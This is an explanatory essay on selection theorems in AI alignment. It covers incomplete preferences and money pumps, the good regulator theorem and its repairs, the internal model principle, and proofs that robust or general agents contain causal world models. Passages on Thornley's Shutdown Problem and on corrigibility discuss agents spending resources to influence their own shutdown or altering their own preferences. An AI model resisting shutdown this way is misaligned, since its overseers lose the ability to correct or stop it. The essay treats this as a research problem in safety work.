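An agent that has to choose between two options may have no preference between them, either because it is indifferent or because it has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains an extra dollar. But someone with no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. A preferential gap violates completeness.

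In the money pump against gaps, the agent starts with the egg and a dollar. It swaps them for the album, since it has no preference between the two, and then swaps the album for the egg alone, again having no preference. It has lost a dollar, but its preferences didn't require it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. Under this policy, an agent that has given up the egg and the dollar keeps the album rather than swapping it for the egg alone. The policy never requires the agent to act against a preference, provided its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices.

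Wentworth and Lorell reply that an agent with gaps in its preferences also misses gains. Wentworth credits Nate Soares, co-author of MIRI's 2014 agenda, with persuading him that his earlier argument was wrong. Soares's *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* presents their disagreement as a conversation. The character who speaks for Soares says that a system whose resources you cannot drain is agent-like only "with respect to you". Outsiders may be unable to drain a market's resources even when its members fail to make deals that would benefit them all.

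John and David show how this could happen. Suppose that, over a year, someone offers them anchovy on 20 occasions when they have mushroom, and pepperoni on 40 other occasions when they have anchovy. With their vetoes, they refuse all 60 offers. They could instead sign a contract in which John gives up his veto over swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and a single coin toss decides whether David gives up his veto over swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. On average, they would make 20 swaps of each kind. They would have pepperoni on 20 more occasions, mushroom on 20 fewer, and anchovy as often as before, and each man would gain 20 units of utility. If David gave up his veto without a coin toss, he would gain two units on each of 20 swaps and lose one on each of 40. He would only break even, so he would have no reason to sign.

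Once John and David have signed the contract and tossed the coin, a single utility function describes the pair. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that systems with gaps of this kind have an incentive to complete their preferences. They call their argument informal and point out some weaknesses. For example, they assume that John and David agree about which offers are likely, and that the two plan ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade.

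Thornley replied in the comments on *Why Not Subagents?* that a veto is only one way to choose when preferences are incomplete. An agent that expects a later offer of pepperoni can accept anchovy now and get the pepperoni without any contract. An agent that doesn't expect the offer will never notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Wentworth objected that an agent can plan ahead without knowing exactly which offers it will get. Thornley answered that the agent can then treat accepting anchovy as a lottery with some chance of ending in pepperoni, and compare that lottery with keeping its mushroom pizza.

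A commenter thought that accepting anchovy must still be the better strategy because it leads either to pepperoni, which the agent prefers to mushroom, or to anchovy, which the agent cannot rank against mushroom. Thornley replied that this standard produces circular preferences, as an example with four tickets that pay out on a coin toss shows.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Egg and a dollar | Album |
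| 2 | Egg | Egg and a dollar |
| 3 | Album and a dollar | Egg |
| 4 | Album | Album and a dollar |

By the commenter's standard, ticket 1 beats ticket 2, because it pays a dollar more on heads and the agent cannot rank the prizes on tails. Likewise, ticket 2 beats ticket 3, ticket 3 beats ticket 4, and ticket 4 beats ticket 1. An agent that adopted the standard to avoid missing gains would expose itself to the original money pump.

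*Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) supports Thornley's side with formal proofs about an agent that considers whole plans, discards those that are worse than another available plan, and breaks ties using the options it has already passed up. Such an agent neither accepts sure losses nor forgoes sure gains, even under uncertainty. Its preferences may come to look complete to an observer, because once it has chosen between two options it cannot rank, its choice from then on is predictable, though it could just as well have chosen the other option. The paper also proves a limit on how far an agent's preferences can become complete in practice when it meets options it had never considered.

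These results undermine the claim that an agent would complete its preferences on reflection. A selection theorem instead needs the claim, which Wentworth and Lorell also suggest, that evolution or gradient descent will complete the agent's preferences. A selection process adds up results over many trials, so the agent need not know which offers are coming. Thornley accepts that this could happen, but shows that it depends on the environment. Suppose that choosing A sometimes makes the agent lose a later chance of an improved A, while choosing B sometimes makes it lose a later chance of an improved B. If the two situations are equally common, the agent misses out half the time whatever it does, and selection favours neither choice. If the first makes up 60 per cent of cases, an agent that always chooses B misses out only 40 per cent of the time.

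Few environments are perfectly balanced, so I would expect selection to close many gaps.

 

A training score is also a single number, so it ranks outcomes that the agent may be unable to rank. If training closes these gaps in the agent's preferences, which ones it closes would depend on the score and the training environment, both of which developers choose.

This matters because some researchers want agents to have incomplete preferences. *The Shutdown Problem* (Thornley, 2024) proposes training agents this way so that they will let people switch them off. A robot with a preference gap between shutting down at noon and running until evening will not use resources to change which one happens, even if someone makes running until evening slightly more attractive. A robot with complete preferences would have a reason to act in at least one of those cases. Thornley concedes that an agent with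 gaps has no obvious reason to keep them if it can change its own preferences, and he calls this a serious limitation.

### The comparison with complexity theory

DragonGod's review of *Selection Theorems* compares Wentworth's programme with complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires. Complexity theory can show, for example, that any program that sorts ten items by comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons in the worst case, whatever computer it runs on and whoever wrote it. Ten items can come in 3,628,800 orders, and 21 comparisons with two possible results each can distinguish at most 2²¹ of them, or about 2.1 million. DragonGod hopes for equally general guarantees about the safety of AI systems, which would hold across changes in architecture and training methods. What happens in the limit is often easier to prove than what happens at a particular stage,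 and a property that selection favours in the limit should become more reliable as systems grow.

The comparison is weakest where DragonGod sets aside the details of the selection process and considers only its objective. Every correct sorting program has to distinguish all the possible orders of its input. But the robot that aims at a working machine and the one that aims at a green lamp can earn the same score, so the objective alone does not determine which one training will produce.

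DragonGod's example of a negative result also depends heavily on its assumptions. It is the claim that maximizing expected utility does not fit naturally with corrigibility, an agent's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. This applies to advanced agents in general only if they have to maximize expected utility, which Thornley disputes. DragonGod reports that the researcher Jessica Taylor regards the claim as more of a research intuition than a theorem. The review also criticizes coherence theorems for assuming preferences that are complete, never change and do not depend on the past, since people's preferences are not like that.

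Another reader, writing as Vika, thought the programme was directly applicable to machine learning. But Kwa, writing about two years after Wentworth's post, had seen little research on selection theorems since then and wondered whether the problem was too hard for the field.

DragonGod also objects to the word "agent". Describing a calculator as an agent that wants to display correct sums doesn't help anyone predict what it will do. A base language model, trained only to predict text, is much more powerful than a calculator but may be no better described as an agent. DragonGod would replace "agent" with "artifact", meaning anything an optimization process produces, and look for two kinds of theorem. Constructor theorems would start from an objective and derive the properties of the artifacts that optimizing for it produces. Artifact theorems would start from a finished system and work back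 to the objective behind it.

The wider category also includes a sorting program and a decimal approximation to the square root of 2, so a theorem that covers all of it can hardly involve goals or world models. But the category would let researchers ask what training on text prediction selects for without first deciding whether a language model is an agent.

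## The good regulator theorem and its repairs

One of the oldest results about what success requires applies to anything that keeps an outcome steady, whether or not it is an agent. Engineers had usually treated modeling a system as one of several ways to control it. Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, claimed that a model was necessary. They also concluded that the brain must model its surroundings to keep its owner alive efficiently. The paper has more than 1,700 citations, but its theorem is much weaker than the title suggests.

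### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their set-up, a disturbance such as a cold draught affects the state of a system, and a regulator responds with an action. The state and the action together determine an outcome. The regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z),

where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero.

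Suppose the factory robot looks after machines that arrive cold, hot or at the right temperature, each a third of the time. This table gives the outcome of every action.

| Machine arrives | Heat | Leave alone | Cool | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | right | cold | cold | off |
| Right | hot | right | cold | off |
| Hot | hot | hot | right | off |

If the robot leaves every machine alone, the three outcomes are equally likely and the entropy is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If it heats the cold machines, cools the hot ones and leaves the others alone, every machine ends at the right temperature and the entropy is zero. Suppose instead that when a machine arrives at the right temperature, the robot tosses a coin to decide whether to leave it alone or cool it. One machine in six then ends up cold, and the entropy is 0.65 bits. The robot can reduce the entropy by cooling machines that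 arrive at the right temperature less often, because that moves probability from a rare outcome to a common one.

Conant and Ashby prove the general case in the same way. If a regulator takes different actions in the same state, and the outcomes differ, it could lower the entropy by always choosing the action whose outcome is more common overall. An optimal regulator may still choose randomly between actions with the same outcome, such as turning on either of two identical heaters, but Conant and Ashby regard this as unnecessary complexity. The simplest optimal regulator therefore always takes the same action in a given state, so its action is a function of the state. This is all they mean when they call the regulator a model.

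A robot that switches off every machine also meets this definition. The entropy of the outcome is zero, and the robot's action is a constant function of the state, so it doesn't need a thermometer. Alfred Harwood, who discusses such cases in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024), thinks it makes no sense to call this kind of regulator a model. Entropy ignores whether an outcome is good, but requiring a good outcome wouldn't fix the problem. If the robot could fit a valve that brings any machine to the right temperature, it could succeed by always fitting the valve, without any information about the machines.

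The theorem also makes the regulator's job too easy, because in the proof the regulator responds directly to the state and never has to infer it from evidence. As Wentworth observes in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), a regulator that just copied its input would count as a model. The word "every" in the paper's title is also wrong, since Conant and Ashby acknowledge that some regulators that are not models are equally successful, though more complicated than they need to be.

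### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth first gives the regulator an observation X instead of the state S. He then judges it by expected utility instead of entropy. When a regulator minimizes entropy, its best action in one state can depend on how common the other states are. Suppose the robot can leave a faulty machine hot or cold, but never at the right temperature. To minimize entropy, it should choose whichever outcome is more common among the other machines. A robot that maximizes expected utility can choose the best action for each observation separately.

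Its best action then depends only on the posterior distribution, P(S|X), which gives the probability of each state after the observation. Two observations with the same posterior pose the same decision problem, so a regulator without needless variation responds to both in the same way. It acts as if it had calculated the posterior and then discarded the observation. In *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem*, Harwood proves a similar result for entropy. He stresses that these results concern only behaviour.

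To reach a conclusion about what is inside the regulator, Wentworth has the information arrive in two parts. The regulator first receives X and stores a summary of it, M. Later it receives Y, which determines its task, and must act using only M and Y.

For example, the robot inspects a broken machine in the morning and learns its task in the afternoon. Either the motor or the controller is at fault. The task may be to choose which of the two to replace, or to choose between replacing the motor and calling an engineer, who repairs either fault with probability 0.75.

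| Morning observation | Probability that the motor is at fault | Best choice: motor or controller | Best choice: motor or engineer |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Grinding noise | 0.9 | motor | motor |
| Burning smell | 0.9 | motor | motor |
| Warm casing | 0.6 | motor | engineer |
| Nothing unusual | 0.2 | controller | engineer |

If the robot knew in the morning that it would have to choose between the motor and the controller, it could store only the name of the part to replace. Because it might face either task, it has to distinguish a probability of 0.9 from 0.6, and 0.6 from 0.2. It doesn't need to distinguish a grinding noise from a burning smell. The smallest sufficient summary therefore has three possible values, one for each posterior.

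Wentworth proves that this holds generally under four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions. Otherwise it could discard a distinction that it rarely needs. Suppose the robot finds a warm casing on a quarter of mornings and has to choose between the motor and the engineer on one afternoon in a hundred. If it treated 0.6 like 0.9, it would lose only about one success in 2,700 days.
- Information arrives at different times, so the regulator has to store something. Otherwise it could go straight from its observations to an action.
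- The regulator stores as little information as it can while remaining optimal. Otherwise it could keep a recording of the whole inspection, and M would describe the inspection as well as the machine.
- The possible tasks vary enough. For any two different posteriors, at least one task must have different best actions.

If two observations give different posteriors, they require different actions in some task, so M must distinguish them. If they give the same posterior, they require the same action in every task, so a minimal M cannot distinguish them. M therefore corresponds one-to-one with the posterior.

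This improves on the 1970 theorem, but M doesn't have to look like a list of probabilities. The robot could store "red", "amber" or "green" and later look up the colour and the task in a table. M is also a belief about a state, such as which part is broken. It is a world model only if the unknown state includes the rules by which the machine responds to the robot's actions.

Readers of *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* quickly applied it to neural networks, with the training data as X, the network's weights as M and a new input as Y. One reader doubted that real training data is ever varied enough to meet the last condition exactly. Wentworth replied that applying the theorem to a particular network would require carefully matching the network's parts to the theorem's variables. The minimality condition looks at least as troublesome, since a large network may have room to store much more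 than it needs.

### Models that an observer supplies

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite approach. It keeps the claim that every good regulator has a model, but relaxes what counts as having one.

They consider an agent and an environment that change together, step by step and without randomness. Some combinations of agent state and environment state count as good. The agent is a good regulator if, from some starting point, the pair stays among the good combinations forever. For each internal state of the agent, an observer can list the environment states that may accompany it during successful runs. They prove that these lists behave like beliefs. When the agent acts and receives a sensor reading, its new list includes every environment state that someone reasoning carefully from the old list would still consider possible.

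This covers every good regulator, including a doorstop. A doorstop has only one internal state, so the observer attributes to it a single, unchanging belief, roughly that the world is in some state where the door stays open. Virgo and colleagues accept that such a model is trivial. Unlike Conant and Ashby, they decline to conclude from their theorem that anyone designing a regulator might as well begin by building a model.

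### Cancelling a repeating disturbance

Control engineers reached a more demanding result by studying regulators that run for a long time. Under the internal model principle, a controller that eliminates error completely, and keeps doing so when the equipment changes slightly, must contain a model of whatever generates the disturbance. Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved this for linear systems in *The internal model principle for linear multivariable regulators* (1975) and followed it with *The internal model principle of control theory* (1976).

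Suppose a nearby press keeps knocking the robot's arm off target, by 3, −1 and −2 millimetres in turn. At step t, the error e(t) is the push from the press, d(t), plus the robot's correction, u(t). The robot starts by making no correction for three steps, and then follows the rule

u(t) = u(t − 3) − e(t − 3).

The controller repeats its correction from three steps ago, adjusted by the error that remained. The first three errors are 3, −1 and −2. The next three corrections are −3, 1 and 2, which bring the error to zero. The error then stays at zero and carries no information, but the robot still has to push back against the press. The pattern of corrections must therefore come from the controller's memory, which now cycles through three values in time with the press.

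The controller models the rhythm of the pushes but not their strength. If the pushes doubled in size, the controller would cancel them again after three steps. If the press changed to a four-step rhythm, the error would settle into d(t) − d(t − 3), which isn't always zero.

A robot could also play back a recording of −3, 1 and 2 without measuring any errors. But if its motor weakened and delivered only 80 per cent of each correction, a fifth of every push would remain uncorrected. With feedback, the error would shrink to a fifth of its size in each cycle and soon disappear. According to Wonham's *The Internal Model Principle of Control Theory* (2018), perfect regulation using error feedback requires an internal model, and perfect regulation that survives small changes to the system requires both the model and the feedback.

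This complicates Conant and Ashby's judgement that regulation by error is inferior because the regulator has to wait for something to go wrong. A cow whose brain responded only to its blood temperature would have to cool down before it could warm itself up. Conant and Ashby concluded that such regulation could never be perfect. But when a disturbance repeats, past errors carry information about future pushes, and the robot can eliminate the error after one cycle.

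Thobani (2024) argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that this principle and the good regulator theorem both define an internal model so loosely that even systems without one count as having one. The objection is plainly right about the robot that switches off every machine. It seems weaker for the arm's controller, whose memory does predict the next push, but if the push never changed, the controller's "model" would be one constant correction. Relatedly, Harwood explains in *The Internal Model Principle* that the general version of the theorem treats two states as the same if the controller would behave identically in both from then on. For some systems, this leaves only one state to model. Asked whether the principle works as a selection theorem, he answers somewhere between "sort of" and "no".

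Even in the best case, the controller's model is narrower than a world model. It predicts what the press will do next, but not what would happen if the robot moved its arm differently.

### A limit on removing uncertainty

Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a way to measure how much a controller must know. Their bound, from 2000, can be written as

ΔH ≤ ΔH₀ + I.

Here ΔH is the entropy that the controller removes from the system, and ΔH₀ is the most that any fixed action could remove, whatever the starting probabilities. I is the mutual information between the system's initial state and the controller's action, the number of bits each carries about the other.

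Suppose a dial points in one of four directions with equal probability, so its entropy is 2 bits. The robot can turn it by any number of quarter turns. A fixed turn only rearranges the four possibilities, so it removes no entropy. A sensor that reports only which half of the dial the pointer is in gives the robot 1 bit of information, which lets it narrow the final position to two possibilities at best. To make the dial point to zero every time, the robot needs the full 2 bits. If the dial has a button that resets it to zero, however, the robot can press the button without looking, so ΔH₀ is 2 bits and I can be zero.

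An investigator can also use the bound to infer from the outcome how much information the robot's actions carry. If the dial always ends at zero and has no reset button, the actions must carry 2 bits about where the pointer started. The bound doesn't show how the robot stores this information. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, also note that the bound covers only the reduction of entropy in a single step.

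The reset button, the off switch and the valve all let a robot succeed without knowing anything about the state it started in. Such shortcuts are possible when the robot faces one task that it can finish with one action. A button that always sends the dial to zero is not enough if the robot might have to set it to any of the four positions, and no constant correction works against a series of changing pushes. Later theorems therefore vary the tasks, extend them over time, or both. The theorem of Richens and colleagues about agents with many goals does both and also drops Wentworth's requirement that the agent be optimal.

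## Why agents that adapt to changed environments need causal models

A thermostat keeps a room warm as long as its output controls a heater. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, imagines wiring the output to an air conditioner instead. Whenever the temperature drops, the thermostat increases its output, and the room gets even colder. A controller that kept succeeding after every such change would need information about what affects what. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, turn this idea into a theorem, which they describe as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They keep the agent's goal fixed and vary its environment, whereas in separate work Richens and colleagues keep the environment fixed and vary the goal.

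### Causes and interventions

Suppose every anaemia patient at a hospital lacks either iron or vitamin B12, never both, and the doctor cannot tell which. Iron tablets cure only patients who lack iron, and B12 injections cure only those who lack B12. In the hospital's records, 20 per cent of past patients had taken a certain drug for another illness. Of these, 80 per cent lacked B12, compared with 30 per cent of the rest. Overall, 40 per cent lacked B12 (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4), so a doctor who doesn't know which patients have taken the drug does best to give everyone iron.

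The doctor then moves to a ward where every patient has received the drug. If the drug blocks the absorption of B12, 80 per cent of these patients will lack B12, and the doctor should switch to injections. But the records would look the same if other doctors had prescribed the drug for symptoms caused by a lack of B12. In that case, giving everyone the drug does not affect their B12 levels, so 40 per cent still lack B12 and iron is still the better treatment.

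A causal model contains the information that the records leave out. Richens and Everitt use a kind called a causal Bayesian network. It has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects, with no loops, and a table of probabilities for each variable given its direct causes. If the drug affects the deficiency, the network gives the probability of any combination as

P(drug, deficiency) = P(drug) × P(deficiency | drug).

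An intervention replaces the process that normally determines one variable and leaves the other processes unchanged. If the drug causes the deficiency, giving everyone the drug replaces P(drug) but not P(deficiency | drug), so the deficiency rate rises to 80 per cent. If the deficiency causes drug use, the formula is P(deficiency) × P(drug | deficiency). The same intervention then replaces P(drug | deficiency), and P(deficiency) stays at 40 per cent.

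Richens and Everitt use only interventions that one can describe without knowing which way the causal arrows point. A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. It might fix the value, add a constant to it or swap yes and no. "Give the drug only to patients who lack iron" is not local, and it would create a causal loop if the drug affects the deficiency. A mixture of local interventions applies one of them at random.

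A causal influence diagram adds the agent's decision and its utility. The doctor's decision is which treatment to give. The utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise, and it depends on the treatment and the deficiency.

### Reading a probability off a change of treatment

Levine illustrates the proof with an agent that must choose between two treatments, and the doctor can be that agent. An investigator wants to know what the drug does, but can only describe wards to the doctor and see what the doctor prescribes. The investigator knows the utility function and that the doctor always makes the best choice.

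The doctor prescribes B12 when told that everyone on the ward has received the drug. This shows only that p, the probability that the drug leaves a patient short of B12, is above one half. To find p, the investigator describes a ward where a proportion q of the patients have received the drug and someone has made sure that the rest lack iron. The doctor cannot tell the two groups apart. The proportion who lack B12 is pq, so the doctor should prescribe B12 if pq is above one half and iron if it is below. If the doctor switches treatment at q = 0.625, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8.

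On a ward where nobody has received the drug, the doctor prescribes iron, so the investigator mixes in patients who certainly lack B12. If r is the probability of lacking B12 without the drug, the proportion who lack it on the mixed ward is rq + (1 − q). The doctor switches prescriptions at q = 5/7, so r is 0.3. Since p and r differ, the drug affects the deficiency.

The investigator can now work out the proportion s of patients who normally take the drug. When ordinary patients are mixed with patients who certainly lack B12, the doctor switches treatments at q = 5/6, which means that 40 per cent of ordinary patients lack B12. Therefore 0.8s + 0.3(1 − s) = 0.4, so s is 0.2. The investigator has recovered the whole causal model from the doctor's choices between two treatments, although the doctor never observed either variable in any patient.

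The general proof uses the same method. It starts with the direct causes of the utility and works back to their causes, fixing other variables so that each switching point leaves only one unknown probability to solve for.

### The general result

Richens and Everitt prove that if an agent acts optimally under every mixture of local interventions, its policies determine the arrows and probabilities for all the variables that influence the utility, directly or indirectly. The theorem has exceptions. For example, a variable might make an outcome more erratic without changing its average, and an agent that maximizes expected utility would never respond to it. But an environment with randomly chosen probabilities and utilities has zero probability of being an exception.

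Real agents make mistakes, so Richens and Everitt also consider agents whose regret is at most δ. Regret here is the shortfall in expected utility, without the division that Nayebi uses. On the first mixed ward, the cure rates of the two treatments differ by |1.6q − 1|, so a doctor whose regret is at most 0.05 could switch treatments at any q between about 0.594 and 0.656. The investigator would then estimate p to be between 0.76 and 0.84. If the regret is at most 0.01, the estimate lies between 0.792 and 0.808. Richens and Everitt prove that, in general, the error is zero when the regret is zero and grows in proportion to the regret when the regret is small.

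An investigator studying an imperfect agent may miss weak causes. If the drug raised the probability of lacking B12 only from 0.30 to 0.32, a regret of 0.05 would be enough to hide the effect. The method leaves out any arrow it cannot confirm, so the recovered graph may lack arrows but contains no false ones. Richens and Everitt tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables. The method recovered the causal structure much more accurately than random guessing, even from agents with fairly high regret.

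They also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to find low-regret policies under such interventions. The same model works for any utility that depends on the same variables. For example, if iron tablets turned out to have unpleasant side effects, someone with the investigator's model could work out when the tablets were still worth prescribing.

These results show a limit on what training can achieve. A program that learns only from the hospital's old records is not guaranteed to do well on the ward where everyone has received the drug, however many records it has, because the records fit either direction of the arrow. It needs either further assumptions or data from changed wards. Richens and Everitt conclude that training across many environments gives an agent an incentive to learn a causal model, but that this incentive is useless if the training data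 do not determine the model.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The theorem applies only if no single decision is best in every environment. This excludes cases with a shortcut, such as the dial's reset button or a tablet containing both iron and B12.

The investigator also has to know the utility function. A doctor who switches at q = 0.625 may value both cures equally and act on a probability of 0.8, or may value curing a lack of B12 twice as much and act on a probability of only 0.53. In this small example, the investigator could distinguish the two by describing a ward where someone has set the deficiencies themselves in known proportions. A doctor who values the cures equally would switch when half the patients lacked B12, and the other doctor would switch at a third. This test assumes that the doctor believes the description and maximizes expected utility. Levine notes that, without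 further assumptions, nobody can recover both a goal and a model from behaviour alone.

The most demanding assumption is that the agent has a good policy for every described intervention, on every relevant variable and in every mixture. Suppose the doctor could do well only in wards where everyone or nobody had received the drug. The investigator would then learn only that p is above one half and r is below it. Richens and Everitt expect agents that can handle fewer changes to reveal a less complete model. They also require the agent to do well when some of its observations are hidden, which they count as a local intervention. A critical commentary on the Alignment Forum, *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, objects that this is an additional requirement, because hiding an observation changes what the decision depends on, not the value of a variable.

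The proof lets the investigator make unlimited queries and get exact answers. Levine lists as an open problem how many queries would be enough if each returned a single action sampled from the agent's policy.

The same commentary points out that the investigator chooses the variables. The method shows which causal relations among those variables the agent's behaviour implies, but not whether the agent itself divides the world into those variables or has a separate component that deserves to be called a "world model".

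### Decisions that change the environment

Richens and Everitt assume that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables on which the utility depends. The doctor example satisfies this assumption because its utility compares the treatment directly with the patient's original deficiency. In reality, iron tablets improve the patient's health by raising the level of iron in the blood, so a diagram that included this level would violate the assumption. So would almost any diagram of the factory robot, which succeeds by loosening bolts and replacing parts. Richens and Everitt expect their theorems to extend to such cases because they use the assumption mainly to simplify the proofs.

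Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents that adapt to changed environments must have learned a causal model in these cases too. They also show how to apply their results to tasks in which an agent acts repeatedly and can observe only part of its environment's state.

Their shorter paper, *Causal Discovery with Adaptable AI Agents* (2025), gives an algorithm for recovering the causal model. Like the earlier proof, the algorithm works backwards from the utility and looks for the points at which the agent switches decisions. In one example, the agent's decision affects a variable X, and the investigator wants to know whether X affects another variable, Y. With X set to 0, the agent switches at q = 5/7, which implies a probability of 0.7 that Y is 0. With X set to 1, the implied probability is 0.1,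 so X affects Y.

However, the algorithm does not recover how the decision affects X. Applied to the factory robot, it could recover how a loose bolt affects the machine, but not how likely the wrench is to loosen the bolt. An investigator would need both to predict the results of each of the robot's actions. The algorithm also requires an optimal agent, a known utility function, and a list of the decision's direct causes, its direct effects, and the other direct causes of those effects. In the shorter paper, Ceriscioli and Mohan leave agents with low but non-zero regret to later work.

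They also consider two agents that share a utility function. An investigator who questions one robust agent can recover the model and use it to find the best policy for the other. In their example, the only thing the second agent can observe is irrelevant to the task.

### Is the argument circular?

A sceptic might suspect that Richens and Everitt's theorem assumes its own conclusion. The investigator tells the doctor that everyone has received the drug, and the doctor responds well. Responding well seems to require already knowing what the drug does.

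Part of the worry is that the agent is told about changes in its environment, whereas real agents have to detect them through their senses. The Alignment Forum commentary observes that this information reaches the agent from outside the causal diagram. Richens and Everitt reply that being told only makes the task easier. The theorem also applies to an agent that does well without being told, because one can tell it anyway and let it ignore the message. An agent that isn't told about a change therefore needs at least the same information as one that is. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* shows that an agent that has to work out its environment from experience must also meet further requirements.

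The message "Everyone has received the drug" also doesn't contain what the investigator recovers. It describes what somebody did to the patients, and doesn't mention B12 or the figure of 80 per cent, which the doctor has to supply. The theorem assumes nothing about how the doctor does this. The doctor could use a rule of thumb, a long table of wards or a neural network that nobody understands, and before the proof it was reasonable to hope that some such method would work without causal information. Earlier research had shown what causal knowledge is needed to carry conclusions from one environment to another, but only for reasoners whose assumptions are all causal. Richens and Everitt say that using this research to draw the same conclusion about agents in general would be "proof by assumption".

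This is a good reply to the charge of circularity, but the premise is still as hard to establish as the conclusion. Richens and Everitt have shown that an agent adapts well to every local intervention if and only if it has a causal model. Anyone who doubts that a system has information about causes should therefore also doubt that it would adapt to every such change, and a good record in a few environments doesn't establish either. A doctor who knew nothing about the drug would correctly prescribe iron on every ordinary ward, but would cure 20 per cent of the patients instead of 80 on the ward where everyone had received the drug.

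## Why agents that achieve many goals contain a world model

Unlike the doctor, who had one aim and had to cope with changing wards, the factory robot works in a factory that stays the same while its owner keeps giving it new goals. *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), the conference version of the paper that introduced the robot, proves that if the robot does well on enough goals that take many steps, its policy reveals how the factory works.

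This result bears on an old dispute about whether an intelligent agent needs a model of the world. In 1991 the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that "the world is its own best model". A robot can check whether a bolt is stuck by looking at it, so it doesn't need to store a picture of the bolt. Engineers still distinguish model-based systems, which learn to predict their environment and plan with the predictions, from model-free systems, which learn directly what to do. Model-free systems have done well on a wide range of tasks, which suggests that developers might reach general ability without the difficulty of modeling the world. But a robot can't see how likely a stuck bolt is to come loose just by looking at it, and some goals require the robot to know that likelihood.

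### The theorem and its assumptions

The environment is a controlled Markov process with finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that never change. The robot must be able to get from any state to any other through some series of actions, which excludes a factory where it can damage itself beyond repair. The robot sees the full state, and its policy is deterministic, so it always takes the same action given the same history and goal.

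The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in it. "Go to the store, pick up a wrench, return to the machine" has depth 3. If a goal offers alternatives, its depth is that of the longest one. The theorem requires the robot's regret to be at most δ on every goal of depth n or less. Regret is again the shortfall from the best possible probability of success, as a fraction of that probability. The theorem assumes nothing about how the robot works, how it was trained, or whether its preferences are rational.

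Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. Theorem 1 states that the robot's policy determines an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For P = 0.5 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.07 if δ is 0 and at most 0.10 if δ is 0.5. Longer goals can make up for poor performance. For n = 10,001, the error is at most 0.07 even if δ is 0.99, which means the robot may succeed only a hundredth as often as the best policy.

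### Reading a probability off the robot's first move

Suppose that turning the wrench on a stuck bolt loosens it with probability 0.7. An investigator who doesn't know this figure gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can raise its left arm and then turn the wrench on a stuck bolt ten times, with at most k of the turns succeeding, or it can raise its right arm first and have more than k succeed. Between turns it has to get back to a stuck bolt, with no time limit.

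The robot's first move, raising one arm, commits it to one alternative. After that it can't influence the number of successes, because the goal requires it to turn the wrench every time. So it can only improve its chances by raising the arm that goes with the more likely result.

| k | Probability of at most k successes | Probability of more than k | Best first move |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right arm |
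| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | right arm |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | left arm |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left arm |

An optimal robot switches arms between k = 6 and k = 7. The investigator divides the midpoint, 6.5, by the number of attempts, 10, to estimate P as 0.65. The robot would switch at the same place for any P between about 0.645 and 0.741, so ten attempts can't narrow P down any further.

A robot that makes mistakes may switch in a slightly different place. If its regret is at most 0.37, it still has to switch between 6 and 7, because switching earlier or later would raise its regret above that limit. If its regret can be as high as 0.5, it might switch one place earlier or later.

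More attempts give a more precise answer because the proportion of successes becomes more predictable. In 1,000 attempts, the probability of 650 successes or fewer is less than one in 1,000. A robot that bet on this result would almost always fail at a goal that the best policy would almost always achieve, which even a δ of 0.99 does not permit. A robot that usually fails can still reveal an accurate model because it only has to avoid bets that are almost certain to fail, and these include nearly all wrong bets when there are enough attempts.

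Each attempt uses two sub-goals, one to reach a stuck bolt and turn the wrench and one for the result. The first move adds one more, so ten attempts need a depth of 21 and 50 attempts need a depth of 101. The investigator repeats the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. For each combination, the proof uses only about as many goals as there are attempts, although the theorem is stated for all goals up to depth n. With 50 attempts, the investigator can find the value of k at which an optimal robot switches without watching it turn a bolt, by asking about six questions that each halve the range of k.

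The robot must be deterministic. A robot that tossed a coin to choose an arm would succeed half the time whatever the value of k, so its regret on these goals would never exceed 0.5, yet it would contain no information about bolts. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose at random, provided δ is below one half, and to agents that observe only part of their environment.

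### How tight the bound is

Richens and colleagues also state that, when δ is small and n is large, the error scales as δ/√n plus a term in 1/n. This seems to conflict with the main formula, because when δ is 0 the error would shrink like 1/n according to this statement but only like 1/√n according to the formula.

The appendix resolves the conflict by proving two separate bounds. The main formula comes from a version of Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any number of attempts and any δ below 1, and is generous as a result. The other bound approximates the number of successes by a normal curve. With N attempts, it limits the error to roughly

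δ√( πP(1 − P) / (8N) ) + 3/N.

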